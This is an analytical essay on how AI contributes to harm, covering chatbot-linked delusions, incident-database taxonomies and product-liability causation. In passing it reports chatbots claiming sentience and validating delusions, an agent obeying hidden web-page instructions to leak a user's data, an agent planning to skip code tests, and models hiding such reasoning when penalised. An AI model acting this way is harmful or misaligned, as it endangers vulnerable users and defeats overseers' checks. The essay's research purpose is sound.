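Once that user believed the character was alive, the chatbot became the target of a belief as well as a writing tool.

People hold several kinds of harmful belief about AI. Tong and colleagues describe cases reported in the press of users who thought they had met a sentient or godlike AI, including one who was given the title "spark bearer" for supposedly bringing a persona called Lumina to life. Other people see AI as an enemy. *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* (Hudon and Pagé, 2026) examines 29 Quebec legal decisions about people with psychosis whose delusions involved AI or related technology. In 14 decisions, the person believed that AI was watching, torturing or otherwise targeting them, and in 12, that it controlled their thoughts, behaviour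 or life.

### Machines that did nothing

The "target of belief" label applies whatever the AI did, and psychiatrists have long met patients with delusions about machines that did nothing. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) begins its history in 1810 with James Tilly Matthews, who believed that an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. In 1919 Viktor Tausk described patients who blamed their thoughts and movements on "influencing machines" that used the most advanced technology of the time. More recent patients have believed that they had a computer chip in their brain. These devices were not real and could not have made the patients ill, so the content of a delusion is not evidence of its cause.

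Radio and television appeared in delusions soon after they appeared in homes. In Slovenian psychiatric records from 1881 to 2000, delusions of influence and control became significantly more common after the adoption of radio and television. In a US outpatient programme between 2016 and 2024, 104 of the 201 patients with delusions had delusions about technology. The odds of such delusions rose by about 15% a year, with a plausible range of 1% to 31%. Psychiatrists call this pathoplasticity, meaning that themes such as surveillance and control stay the same while the details change with the surrounding culture.

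Some patients with delusions about the internet had only heard of it and had never used it or a computer. The same seems to happen with AI. The Vanderbilt hospital team found 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

This history doesn't prove that technology never causes psychosis. The old records show what patients believed, not how many people fell ill because of a new device. Bokhari and colleagues cite a report of three previously well people who developed psychosis in connection with the internet. They also admit that pathoplasticity is hard to refute, because any new gadget in a delusion can be read as confirming the idea.

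### Existing, inviting and asserting

People can form a belief about an AI system because its design encouraged the belief or its outputs stated it, but they can also form one when the system has done nothing but exist. The system contributed to the harm only in the first two cases.

Torous gives the example of a person developing schizophrenia who thinks a chatbot has supernatural powers. The chatbot may have done nothing to prompt this belief beyond existing. People who aren't ill also talk about AI in religious terms without any encouragement from a chatbot. *Blessed by the algorithm* (2020) collected posts in which Twitter users described people and videos as "blessed by the algorithm", often as a joke.

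A chatbot's design invites a belief when it makes the belief easier to hold, for example by giving the chatbot a human voice or having it talk about its feelings or bring up something the user mentioned weeks ago. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, Carlbring and Andersson recommend removing cues that imply agency, sentience or special access to personal information, because patients can absorb these into their delusions. This recommendation comes from a commentary, not an experiment. A company could test it by comparing how often users come to believe a chatbot is conscious when it has a particular feature and when it doesn't.

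The point at which a technology invites a delusion is hard to define. Bokhari and colleagues cite a theory that modern technology suits delusions partly because its workings are hidden and it acts at a distance. Nearly all electronics have these properties, so counting them as invitations would make almost every device a contributor. A social media feed is harder to classify. A user who thinks the feed is reading their mind is wrong, but its designers did build it to predict what that user wants to see.

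Assertion is the easiest to establish because it leaves a transcript. Moore and colleagues found that chatbots claimed or implied sentience in the logs of 18 of 19 participants. One chatbot wrote, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." One participant wanted to kill people at an AI company that he thought had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her, then seek retribution if he still wanted it.

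A chatbot's claim to be sentient isn't necessarily the source of a user's belief that it is. All 19 users at some point treated the chatbot as sentient, and chatbots were 2.3 times more likely to claim sentience in the three messages after a user had treated them as a person. Many of the claims may therefore have agreed with what the user already thought. In those cases, the chatbot would still have contributed by strengthening the belief.

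These distinctions are also useful outside psychiatry. Suppose a man persuades his neighbours to invest in a trading AI that he says can't lose money, then spends their money on himself. If he never had any software, AI is the target of a harmful belief and contributed as little to the harm as the air loom did. If he had a real system that sent the neighbours false profit reports, the belief appeared in the system's own outputs.

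### Why one case can have several roles

The four roles do not form one scale because they describe different aspects of a case. Whether the AI is a trigger or an amplifier depends on the person's prior state and on what would have happened without the AI. Co-creator describes a process, and target of belief describes the content of a belief. One case can therefore fit several roles, just as one road accident can involve a wet road, a drunk driver and a bus.

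Trigger and amplifier are the only roles that exclude each other, and they do so only once the investigator has settled which harm is in question and what counts as a history of it. The AI can be a trigger, an amplifier or neither. In each case, it may or may not be a co-creator, and may or may not be the target of a belief. That makes 12 combinations (3 × 2 × 2), or 11 without the one in which the AI has no role, but the typology has only four names for them.

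The coders in the Vanderbilt study gave each of the 28 patients at most one role, which hid these combinations. The team had selected all 28 because chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis, and that included the six "object" patients. A reader who saw only their label could easily conclude that the chatbot had not affected them. Allowing only one label per patient may also help explain why there were no coauthor cases. Any patient who built a delusion with a chatbot would also have had a prior state, and the coders could have labelled that instead.

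Augustin and colleagues' use of the typology fits this reading. Their two pathways are amplifier and catalyst. A chatbot and a user could build up a delusion together in either pathway, so that process isn't a third pathway in their account.

The roles also don't form a ranking from most serious (trigger) to least serious (target of belief). An amplifier can add far more risk for each vulnerable person than a trigger adds for each healthy one, as heavy chatbot use did in the earlier table of invented figures.

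### One invented case

Suppose a 34-year-old woman packs orders in a warehouse at night. She had a manic episode at 22, has been well since, and stopped taking lithium in March. In April she starts talking to a voice chatbot about moving house, often until noon. She mentions that her neighbour may have been in her flat. The chatbot agrees that this is worrying and suggests listing signs, such as moved shoes or a warm kettle, and her list grows to four pages.

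In May she decides that the chatbot is a woman the company has locked up, and that the neighbour works for the company. When she asks the chatbot, it replies that it has waited a long time for someone to notice. A week later she breaks down the neighbour's door.

| Dimension | What a coder could record | Main evidence | Role it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior state | One manic episode 12 years earlier, well since, stopped lithium in March | Medical file | Amplifier, not trigger |
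| Difference made | A relapse was likely anyway; the broken door was perhaps less likely; low confidence | Timing, sleep, similar patients | Amplifier, if it made any difference |
| Process | The chatbot agreed about the neighbour, introduced the list, and confirmed that it was a captive after she suggested it | Chat log | Co-creator |
| Belief content | The neighbour is coming in; the chatbot is a captive woman | Interview and chat log | Target of belief |

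The chatbot is probably an amplifier, a co-creator and a target of belief here, and changing one fact at a time shows that these three roles are separate. If she had never been ill before and would otherwise have stayed well, the chatbot would be a trigger instead of an amplifier, even with the same messages. If she had suspected only the neighbour, the chatbot would not be a target of belief, but it would still have supplied the list. If the chatbot had refused to discuss the neighbour and denied being a captive, it would not be a co-creator, but she might have believed in the captive woman anyway.

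Ms A, the patient with the lost brother, is a real example of the same overlap. She had never been psychotic before. The logs show that ChatGPT helped build her belief about her brother, and she also thought that ChatGPT was testing her. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) regards this combination as a distinctive feature of the emerging cases, in which the AI is often both the medium in which people express a delusion and its subject.

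### Do overlapping labels matter in a clinic?

A psychiatrist could reasonably reply that doctors routinely use overlapping labels, which are useful without forming a single scale. In the diagnosis "chronic viral hepatitis", doctors use "chronic" to describe how long the disease has lasted, "viral" to narrow down which drugs to consider, and "hepatitis" to identify the liver as the organ to examine.

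The four roles can work in the same way. If the chatbot may be an amplifier, the psychiatrist asks about sleep and hours of use. If it may be a co-creator, someone should read the chat log. If it seems to be only the target of a belief, taking it away probably won't stop the illness. Torous told the Harvard Gazette that he would like people to ask whether the AI is the catalyst instead of whether a case is AI psychosis. A clinician can try to answer that without deciding whether the AI also played another role.

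This is a good defence of the typology as a set of prompts, which is a large part of what its creators wanted. But the abstract on the Division of Digital Psychiatry's website says that the typology can help companies develop specific safeguards as well as let clinicians identify worrying patterns of use, and a company would want to know how common each role is. Torous thinks that the co-author, object and amplifier roles seem more common than the catalyst role, though he concedes that "our terminology is messy here." A case can fit more than one role, just as an illness can be both chronic and viral. If coders can give each case only one label, the shares depend partly on which correct label they prefer.

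### Four fields instead of four labels

It's better to record prior state, difference made, process and belief content as separate fields, as in the table, than to let coders tick every role that applies. Ticking every role is the simplest repair and would fix the counting problem, but a tick beside "amplifier" would still combine the patient's history, which someone can look up, with a judgement about what would have happened if the patient had never used the chatbot.

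A researcher can then work out the roles from the fields. The typology's two definitions of a catalyst differ on whether an earlier depression counts. Because the history has its own field, the researcher can apply either definition without rereading the files.

Each field needs slightly different rules:

- Prior state should include the source of the history, since a relative's memory and a hospital file aren't equally reliable.
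- Difference made should name the outcome, because the chatbot may have made no difference to whether the woman relapsed but a large difference to what she did to the door. Coders also need to be able to enter "none", "helped" and "unknown."
- Process should say who introduced each important idea. If a belief is about the AI, this field should also say whether the AI merely existed, invited the belief or asserted it.
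- Belief content has to allow several entries. In the 15 Quebec decisions in which AI was central to the delusion, Hudon and Pagé's theme counts add up to 45, an average of three per case.

Researchers already make some of these distinctions. Moore and colleagues use one code for a user treating the chatbot as sentient and another for the chatbot claiming to be sentient. Mehta and colleagues measured how users and chatbots influenced each other but did not record what any delusion was about.

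Hudon and Pagé's results show why the separation is useful. They coded whether AI was central to the delusion separately from whether the person had been violent and whether the decision tied the violence to beliefs about AI. Violence occurred in 12 of the 15 central cases and 8 of the other 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. The decisions directly tied violence to beliefs about AI in 9 of the central cases and 2 of the others. That gap partly results from the coding, because a delusion could count as central if the person used AI to justify their behaviour. The counts also don't show what any AI system did. Even with these limits, a single category of "AI-related violence" would have hidden the difference between being violent and explaining the violence by reference to AI.

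More fields also give coders more to disagree about. Hudon and Pagé did not measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent coders give the same answers, corrected for chance. Moore and colleagues did. For chatbots misrepresenting their abilities, agreement between their AI coder and the human majority was 0.08, barely better than chance, while agreement among the humans was 0.45. Separate fields at least show readers when coders agree about a patient's history but disagree about what the chatbot did.

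The fields also work for harms that don't involve delusions. For the lettings agency whose model passed over applicants with foreign surnames, the prior state is that one agent was already doing this across forty flats. The difference made is the extra rejections across the other 360 flats, and the process is training on the agent's past decisions. The belief field stays empty because the harm doesn't require anyone to believe anything about AI.

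## Causal labels in AI incident databases

Most recorded AI harms have nothing to do with delusions, and researchers who want to know how AI contributed to a harm usually start with an incident archive. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three schemes that outside researchers have applied to the archive, and each handles cause differently. But editors must judge causation before any labelling begins, because an event only counts as an AI incident if the AI was close enough to the harm.

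### How close does the AI have to be?

CSET has one of the stricter tests for AI harm. It requires a victim (a person, place or thing), a harm that happened or could reasonably have happened, and a direct link between that harm and an AI system's behaviour. The coder must be able to trace a "chain of harm", the series of events that leads from the AI's deployment to the damage. The AI doesn't have to be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently.

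CSET illustrates the test with two crashes. In 2017 a driverless metro train ran into a wall in Delhi. The train used AI, but it crashed because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check, so CSET doesn't count this as an AI harm. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. CSET classes this death as an AI harm because the car's model was poor at classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised the victim too late.

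"Direct" is a slightly misleading word for this test, because the causal chain can include human choices. CSET also counts deepfake pornography, for example, where a person decides to make and share the images. The test mainly excludes AI that made no difference to the outcome.

Whether a case passes the counterfactual test, under which the harm must not have occurred without the model, depends on how the coder describes the outcome. When a fraudster uses a model to write a bank letter, the case passes if the coder records the letter itself as the harm, because that letter would not have existed without the model. If the coder instead records the victim's loss of her savings, the case fails, because she might have lost them anyway.

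The OECD's definition is looser because it includes harms that AI leads to "directly or indirectly" and doesn't specify how to establish the link. The OECD also has a separate class, "AI hazards", for events that could plausibly lead to an incident (quoted in Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*).

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses the same phrase, "directly or indirectly", but its definition of a *serious incident* covers only grave outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider of a high-risk system has to report an incident once it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider therefore makes the first causal judgement about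 its own system. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Risks Count?* that the provider reports to market surveillance authorities but not to the public.

| Scheme | Required link between AI and harm | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | The harm would not have occurred if the AI had been absent or behaved differently | A coder, from published reports |
| AI Incident Database | The AI allegedly played an important part | An editor, from published reports |
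| OECD | The AI's development, use or malfunction led to the harm directly or indirectly | Whoever applies the definition |
| EU AI Act | The same wording, for serious harms only | First the provider, then the authorities |
| US crash-reporting order | The driving system was on shortly before the crash | Nobody has to |

### Reporting crashes without finding a cause

The last row is for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect in June 2025 and is due to expire in April 2028. It covers Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which can steer and control speed but require the driver to stay attentive, and automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions.

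Named manufacturers and operators must report a crash if one of these systems was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash through the end of the crash. An attempt to switch the system on counts even if the system did not engage. The company has five days to report if the crash killed someone, sent anyone to hospital, set off an air bag, or struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle was towed away, and companies report most lesser crashes monthly.

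NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report crashes whether or not they have verified the information or agree with it. If a car in automated mode is stopped at a red light and a lorry hits it from behind, injuring the passenger, the company must report the crash, although the automation did nothing wrong and CSET would probably leave it out. Contribution matters only when the car was not part of the collision. The order then counts the car as involved if it contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's crash, for example by braking suddenly.

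The 30-second window catches crashes that a narrower rule would miss. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes NHTSA investigations that found many cases in which a car's autopilot handed control to the driver less than a second before impact. If companies had to report only crashes in which the system was on at impact, they could leave out some of the crashes in which automation mattered most.

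This approach of collecting cases first and working out the cause later is familiar in epidemiology. The window resembles the one in a case-crossover study, but the order collects no data for a comparison window. It also doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far these travel.

Crash counts can mislead without mileage figures. If one company reports 100 crashes over 50 million miles and another reports 40 over 10 million, the second has fewer crashes but twice the crash rate. NHTSA also warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes because it learns about more of them.

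A similar rule for chatbots would be harder to use. If hospitals had to report every psychiatric admission of someone who had used a chatbot in the previous week, the total would be hard to interpret because, as with OpenAI's 0.07% figure, there would be no comparison rate.

### Six ways that AI leads to harm

Once an event is in an archive, coders can label how the harm came about. Hoffmann, a research fellow at CSET, describes six mechanisms.

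| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | A user does harm that the developer didn't intend | State-sponsored hackers use ChatGPT for phishing |
| Attack | Someone exploits a weakness in the system | Users word their prompts to get round ChatGPT's safeguards |
| AI failure | The system makes an error, malfunctions or gives biased output | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculates disabled people's hours of home care |
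| Failure of human oversight | The person supervising the system doesn't catch or overrule its errors | Drivers stop paying attention when the car is partly driving itself |
| Integration harm | The system works as intended but does harm in that setting | Starbucks scheduling software leaves staff with unpredictable hours |

The six mechanisms come from earlier CSET work in which annotators applied the harm framework to more than 200 incidents. Hoffmann noticed that the chains of harm followed repeated patterns and turned those patterns into the mechanisms. But the annotators had not chosen those incidents at random, and the database had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023. Hoffmann therefore also classified a random sample of 200 incidents.

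AI failure was the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents, or 44.5% of the sample. Allowing for sampling error, the share in the whole database is plausibly between about 38% and 51%.

In another 48 incidents, nearly a quarter, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether someone had misused a system or built it to do harm. Outsiders usually can't see which model is inside a product. A website that makes fake nude images might run a model built for that or a general image generator whose developer forbids this use. A government could ban the product in the first case, but in the second the image generator's developer may also need better safeguards.

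The random sample is a reasonable check that the six mechanisms cover the incidents in the database. It is weaker evidence that each incident got the right label, since Hoffmann doesn't report how often a second coder would have agreed. Where it was unclear whether a company meant to do harm or only failed to foresee it, Hoffmann assumed the harm was unintentional. The finding that most incidents come from unintentional mechanisms depends partly on this assumption.

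An incident can have several mechanisms, which avoids the problem the Vanderbilt coders created by giving each patient only one role. This is useful in one of Hoffmann's cases, in which the testing company ETS used voice recognition to catch people who had sent someone else to take an English test required for UK visas. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree before ETS declared a test invalid, but they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government cancelled thousands of visas.

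Hoffmann files the case under human oversight, but the software also failed, and in Rothman's terms both failures were component causes. Accurate software would have given the reviewers few false accusations to approve, and the reviewers would have stopped many of the false accusations if they had questioned a 97% rate. A buyer of such software can address the failure of review without access to the model.

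The mechanisms don't correspond to the four roles, because they describe what went wrong and whether anyone intended it, but not what would have happened without the AI. The lettings agency's model would count as an AI failure because its output was biased, and it is also an amplifier because the agent was already turning people away.

Chatbot cases are harder to classify. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's delusion all night. If the developer didn't expect this behavior, the case is an AI failure. If the developer wanted an agreeable companion and got one, the same conversation looks more like integration harm. An annotator with the full chat log would still have trouble choosing between the two labels without knowing what the developer intended.

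### Entity, intent and timing

The MIT repository uses a simpler set of causal labels. *Entity* is what a source presents as the main cause of the risk: a human, an AI or something else. *Intent* is whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. *Timing* is whether the risk arose before or after the system's deployment, which the repository takes to mean use by end users rather than only by developers.

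The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives the labels for 988 incidents, which a system developed by Simon Mylius assigned automatically.

| Dimension | Most common label | Second | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI (699) | Human (281) | 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional (560) | Intentional (416) | 12 |
| Timing | Post-deployment (958) | Pre-deployment (22) | 8 |

Timing labels barely distinguish these incidents. Two incidents drawn at random would have different timing labels only about 6% of the time, compared with 42% for entity and 50% for intent. The MIT group designed the labels for risks described in research papers and policy documents, many of which discuss what might go wrong during development. An incident archive mostly contains harms and near misses, which rarely happen before anyone uses the system. Recording whether the harm began soon after a particular update would be more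 useful for an archive.

Entity separates the incidents better but requires the coder to pick a main cause. The two chicken farmers made this mistake when each noticed only the cause that varied on their own farm. In the visa case, either the software or the reviewers could be the main cause, and the label would omit whichever one the coder didn't pick. The definition of a human cause also includes choosing poor training data, so one coder could blame the lettings agent for the model's decisions and another could blame the model for making them.

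Intent is probably the most useful of the three for choosing a remedy, since it separates the fraudster from the son organising his mother's tablets. But the label "intentional" doesn't identify who had the intention. It would apply to both a developer who builds a harmful product and a user who misuses a harmless one, which Hoffmann tried to keep apart.

### Recording what is known and what is only likely

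Coders using the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy record what the system in each incident was for, what kind of AI it used and what technical failure led to the harm. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that coders mark their labels as "known" or "potential", keep the passage from the news report that supports them, and write down their reasoning.

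Suppose a newspaper reports that a translation app turned a polite greeting into an insult. The app's purpose is known, but a specialist can only guess that it used a neural network and that the training data included too few examples of the phrase, so both of those labels would be "potential." If the company later publishes an explanation, another coder can upgrade or correct the labels. Similarly, doctors using the WHO-UMC categories can call a drug a "possible" cause of a reaction instead of leaving it off the form.

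However, the taxonomy covers only technical failures. When someone makes a convincing deepfake of a politician, the software does what its user wanted, so there is no failure to classify. When Paeth and colleagues wrote their paper, coders had applied the taxonomy to 188 of the more than 750 incidents in the database.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan propose a framework for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers. They group the causes of an incident into three kinds:

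- *System factors* come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the code that connects it to tools.
- *Contextual factors* come from the particular task and setting, such as a vague request, a faulty tool or a malicious web page.
- *Cognitive errors* are failures in how the agent takes in information, understands it, makes a decision or acts. They are closest to the harm but arise from the other two.

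In one example, an agent reads a web page that contains hidden instructions and sends its user's private information to a stranger. The malicious page is a contextual factor. A system factor might be that the developer didn't adequately filter what the agent reads. The developer could improve the filter, and whoever runs the agent could block pages known to contain such instructions. Either step might be enough to prevent the incident.

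Some factors could fit under more than one heading, and Ezell and colleagues advise choosing the one that best helps to find a correction. That makes sense for an engineer investigating one incident, but it would be a problem for anyone counting causes across a database, because two investigators could both follow the advice and label the same factor differently.

System factors are also hard to identify from outside. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Even with its own training records, the company later offered only a hypothesis that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. Epidemiologists would call this an interaction, and a journalist who had only the chatbot's replies could not have found it.

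Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers and deployers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and to make them available to investigators. The logs would include the agent's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before acting. In one evaluation, the chain of thought showed that an OpenAI agent planned to cheat by skipping tests of its code. But this evidence isn't fully reliable, because in research that Ezell and colleagues cite, penalising a model for such reasoning led it to hide what it was doing.

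### Which failures go with which harms?

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) labelled both content and cause in 499 incidents involving AI that generates text, images, audio or video. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database and a similar public archive, AIAAIC. Two researchers labelled each incident with up to two harms and every applicable failure mode from a list of 14. A *failure mode* is the specific way in which a system, its users or its setting went wrong.

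In 301 incidents (60%), at least one failure mode concerned how someone had used the system. The most common was malicious use, in 198 incidents. Problems with how developers collected and used data appeared in 86, undisclosed or unwelcome use in 80, and hallucination (a model presenting false information as fact) in 56.

The table pairs several kinds of harm with a failure mode that often accompanied them.

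| Harm (number of times recorded) | Failure mode | Typical incident |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (178) | Malicious use | Someone uses a deepfake to impersonate a company executive |
| Political and economic (106) | Malicious use | Someone spreads a deepfake of a politician |
| Societal and cultural (80) | Undisclosed or unwelcome use | A company replaces artists' work with AI images; a student cheats |
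| Psychological (69) | Malicious use | Someone makes pornographic images of a person without their knowledge |
| Financial and business (62) | Malicious use | A scammer uses a deepfake |
| Privacy and security (47) | Problematic data collection and use | A developer gathers personal data from the internet |
| Human rights and civil liberties (14) | Hallucination | A lawyer gives a court false information from a chatbot |

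These results suggest that the kind of harm often indicates its cause. For example, a guess that political harm came from malicious use would often be right. That guess would be much less useful for societal and cultural harms, where the same pairing of harm and cause covers both artists' complaints and students' cheating.

Part of this pattern comes from how the codes are defined, though. Li and colleagues define malicious use as helping to harm others through means such as disinformation, fraud, defamation and non-consensual sexual imagery. An incident of AI-assisted fraud is therefore almost certain to get both the "financial" harm code and the "malicious use" failure code. We learn less from the association about how such harms come about than we would if the failure modes didn't mention the type of harm.

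The "psychological" row also covers less than its label suggests. Of its 69 records, 46 involve sexualisation and only 5 involve emotional distress, so cases like Ms A's are almost absent. A regulator who used this row to plan for psychological harm in general would concentrate on deepfakes and overlook chatbots that encourage delusions.

The court cases come closest to a proper causal analysis. Li and colleagues coded them as both hallucination and improper use, because the model invented the information and the user failed to check it. They consider both failures necessary for the harm, as in a causal pie with at least two slices.

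In general, Li and colleagues describe their analysis as "strictly correlative." In the abstract of an earlier version, they wrote that most incidents were "caused by" use-related issues, but they changed this to "associated with" in the published abstract. The change is right because the coders had only public reports. When a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been harmed, the coders assumed someone had. In one case, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and the coders assumed the decision was wrong.

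Li and colleagues found that malicious use was the most common failure mode, while Hoffmann found that AI failure was the most common mechanism, though both used the AI Incident Database. Hoffmann sampled all kinds of AI, including driver assistance and facial recognition, which people rarely use to commit fraud. Li and colleagues looked only at generative AI, which makes impersonation easy. Hoffmann's "AI failure" also includes biased output, errors and malfunctions, which Li and colleagues divided among several codes. So neither figure measures the share of all AI harm due to misuse or malfunction.

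### Is cause harder to code than content?

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues studied whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI later caused. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and compared some of them with company filings. Claude Opus 5.5 coded every incident, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, independently coded a fixed 10% sample.

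One label, the risk type, was chosen from the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository and is mostly about content. Another, the "impact layer", recorded whether the harm arose in the system's capabilities, in its interaction with people, or in its wider effects on society. Across three runs, inter-rater agreement was 0.88–0.90 for risk type and 0.73–0.80 for the impact layer.

Agreement between the models' labels was therefore lower for where a harm arose than for what kind of harm it was, even though there were only 3 layers to choose from, compared with 24 risk types. This may be partly because the boundaries between the layers are unclear. If a chatbot endorses a user's delusion, one coder could blame the model's tendency to agree, while another could blame the long conversation that brought out that tendency.

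The models agreed well on which organisation had provided the system (0.86–0.92) but less consistently on which had deployed it (0.66–0.84). Identifying the deployer matters for prevention because deployers often control the setting in which the harm occurs.

This is only modest evidence that cause is harder to code. Both coders are Anthropic models, so they may make the same mistakes and agree on wrong labels. Allmendinger and colleagues also compared the larger model with a human coder on 100 incidents and found agreement of 0.92, but that figure combines all the labels, so it doesn't show how well the model identified the impact layer. Neither coder had to judge what would have happened without the AI, which is the hardest part of assigning a causal role.

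Paeth and colleagues report that repeated work on the definitions and examples in CSET's taxonomy reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences.

### What press-based records can't show

Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents the researchers matched to filings. Nearly everything in the archives therefore depends on someone else noticing the harm and writing about it. In 2023, CSET found that more than 99% of the reports in the AI Incident Database were in English. Hoffmann expects the database to contain too many attention-grabbing incidents and too few integration harms, such as badly planned shifts.

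Uneven press coverage distorts the causal counts as well as the totals. Suppose there are 100 deepfake scams and 100 harmful scheduling systems, and journalists report 30 of the scams but 10 of the scheduling systems. Misuse would then appear to cause three quarters of the incidents, although it caused half. Collecting more press reports wouldn't correct the error if journalists kept the same preferences.

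The archives also don't record how many people used each system without coming to harm, so readers can't use them to tell whether one chatbot is riskier than another. A popular chatbot could easily have more incidents than a more dangerous one with few users.

Harms that build up slowly may never be recorded as incidents, because both archives that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event. Even when such a harm is in an archive, it can be hard to say when it started or how often it occurred. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped the authorities wrongly accuse families of fraud. It isn't clear when the faulty part of the system came into use, or whether editors should record one incident or thousands.

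Details about the model are often missing too, as in the 48 incidents that Hoffmann couldn't classify. Hoffmann recommends mandatory reporting, with detailed information about the system involved. That would help, but Paeth and colleagues warn that some information would still be missing, because companies may not have logged what the system did, someone may have destroyed the logs, or the customer may have modified the model.

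Even complete records would not show whether a harm would have occurred without the AI. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that the answer can be "unattainable", and they argue that investigators should work with the uncertainty, as they do in aviation. A database could follow the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy and mark its causal labels as known or potential. In most incidents based on press reports, the AI's effect on the outcome should be labelled "potential".

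Sometimes the details come out only when someone sues. Arkansas's algorithm drastically cut the home care of many disabled people whose needs had not changed. They complained repeatedly, but neither the state agency nor the software vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code. The code mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme.

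## Causation in product-liability law

The Arkansas lawsuit exposed the errors in the code, but someone who sues over a faulty product also has to show that the fault caused an injury. US courts require the claimant to prove both *factual cause*, meaning that the fault contributed to the harm, and *proximate cause*, meaning that the link is close enough for the defendant to be liable.

### Did the product contribute?

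The standard test for factual cause is the *but-for test*, under which the defendant's wrong caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If the wrong is a defect, the court considers what would have happened with a non-defective product, not with no product at all. In a case about failed brakes, for example, it would ask what would have happened in the same car with working brakes.

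The choice of defect therefore affects what the court has to decide about causation. The patient who stayed up all night in a romance with a chatbot might not have become ill without it. But if the patient's lawyer argues that the defect was the lack of a reminder to stop, the court has to decide whether the patient would have gone to bed if reminded.

The but-for test can excuse two defendants when either one's conduct would have been enough to cause the harm. If two people start separate fires that merge and burn down a house, each can argue that the other fire would have destroyed it anyway. To avoid this result, courts ask whether each fire was a *substantial factor* in the loss. California courts use this wording in negligence cases generally. The state's standard jury instructions describe a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the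 harm. It has to be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. In most cases, a factor doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it, so jurors usually still apply the but-for test.

The leading California case is Mitchell v. Gonzales (1991), in which a 12-year-old boy drowned on an outing with a friend's family. The jury found the friend's parents negligent but found that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of the death. The state's Supreme Court thought this term could have misled jurors into considering only causes close to the death in time and place. Ayanian cites the case in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* and expects causation to decide the negligence and wrongful-death claims against chatbot companies.

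### Is the link close enough?

If factual cause were enough for liability, claimants could sue far too many people. A power company, for instance, contributes to every chatbot conversation that its electricity makes possible. Courts exclude such remote causes mainly by asking whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of that general kind.

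Courts also look for a *superseding cause*, a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. If a garage repairs a car badly and a thief then steals it and deliberately runs someone over, the thief's decision is a superseding cause. But a later crime doesn't have this effect if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who leaves a front-door lock broken can still be liable for a burglary, because the lock is there to keep burglars out.

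US courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause too. They saw it as the deliberate act of the person who died, so someone whose earlier negligence had contributed was usually not liable. Many courts still start from this rule, but with exceptions:

- The defendant's wrong brought about a mental illness that left the person unable to understand the act or resist the impulse. A California appeal court discussed this exception in Tate v. Canonica (1960).
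- The defendant had a special duty to protect the person, as a psychiatric hospital or a jail does.
- The defendant meant to cause serious distress.
- Suicide was a foreseeable result of the defendant's conduct. Some courts now treat this as the main question.

Under the traditional rule, a transcript in which a chatbot helps someone plan a suicide can both help and hurt a family that sues. It is strong evidence that the chatbot contributed to the death, but careful planning also suggests that the person understood the act, which helps the defendant. The family can try to avoid this problem by arguing that suicide was the very risk that made the design defective, just as burglary is the risk that makes a broken lock dangerous.

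### The doubled-risk rule

In a US civil case, the claimant usually has to show that causation is more likely than not, which means a probability above 50%. When the only evidence is a study of groups, some courts calculate this probability from the relative risk (RR), which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among similar people who were not exposed:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

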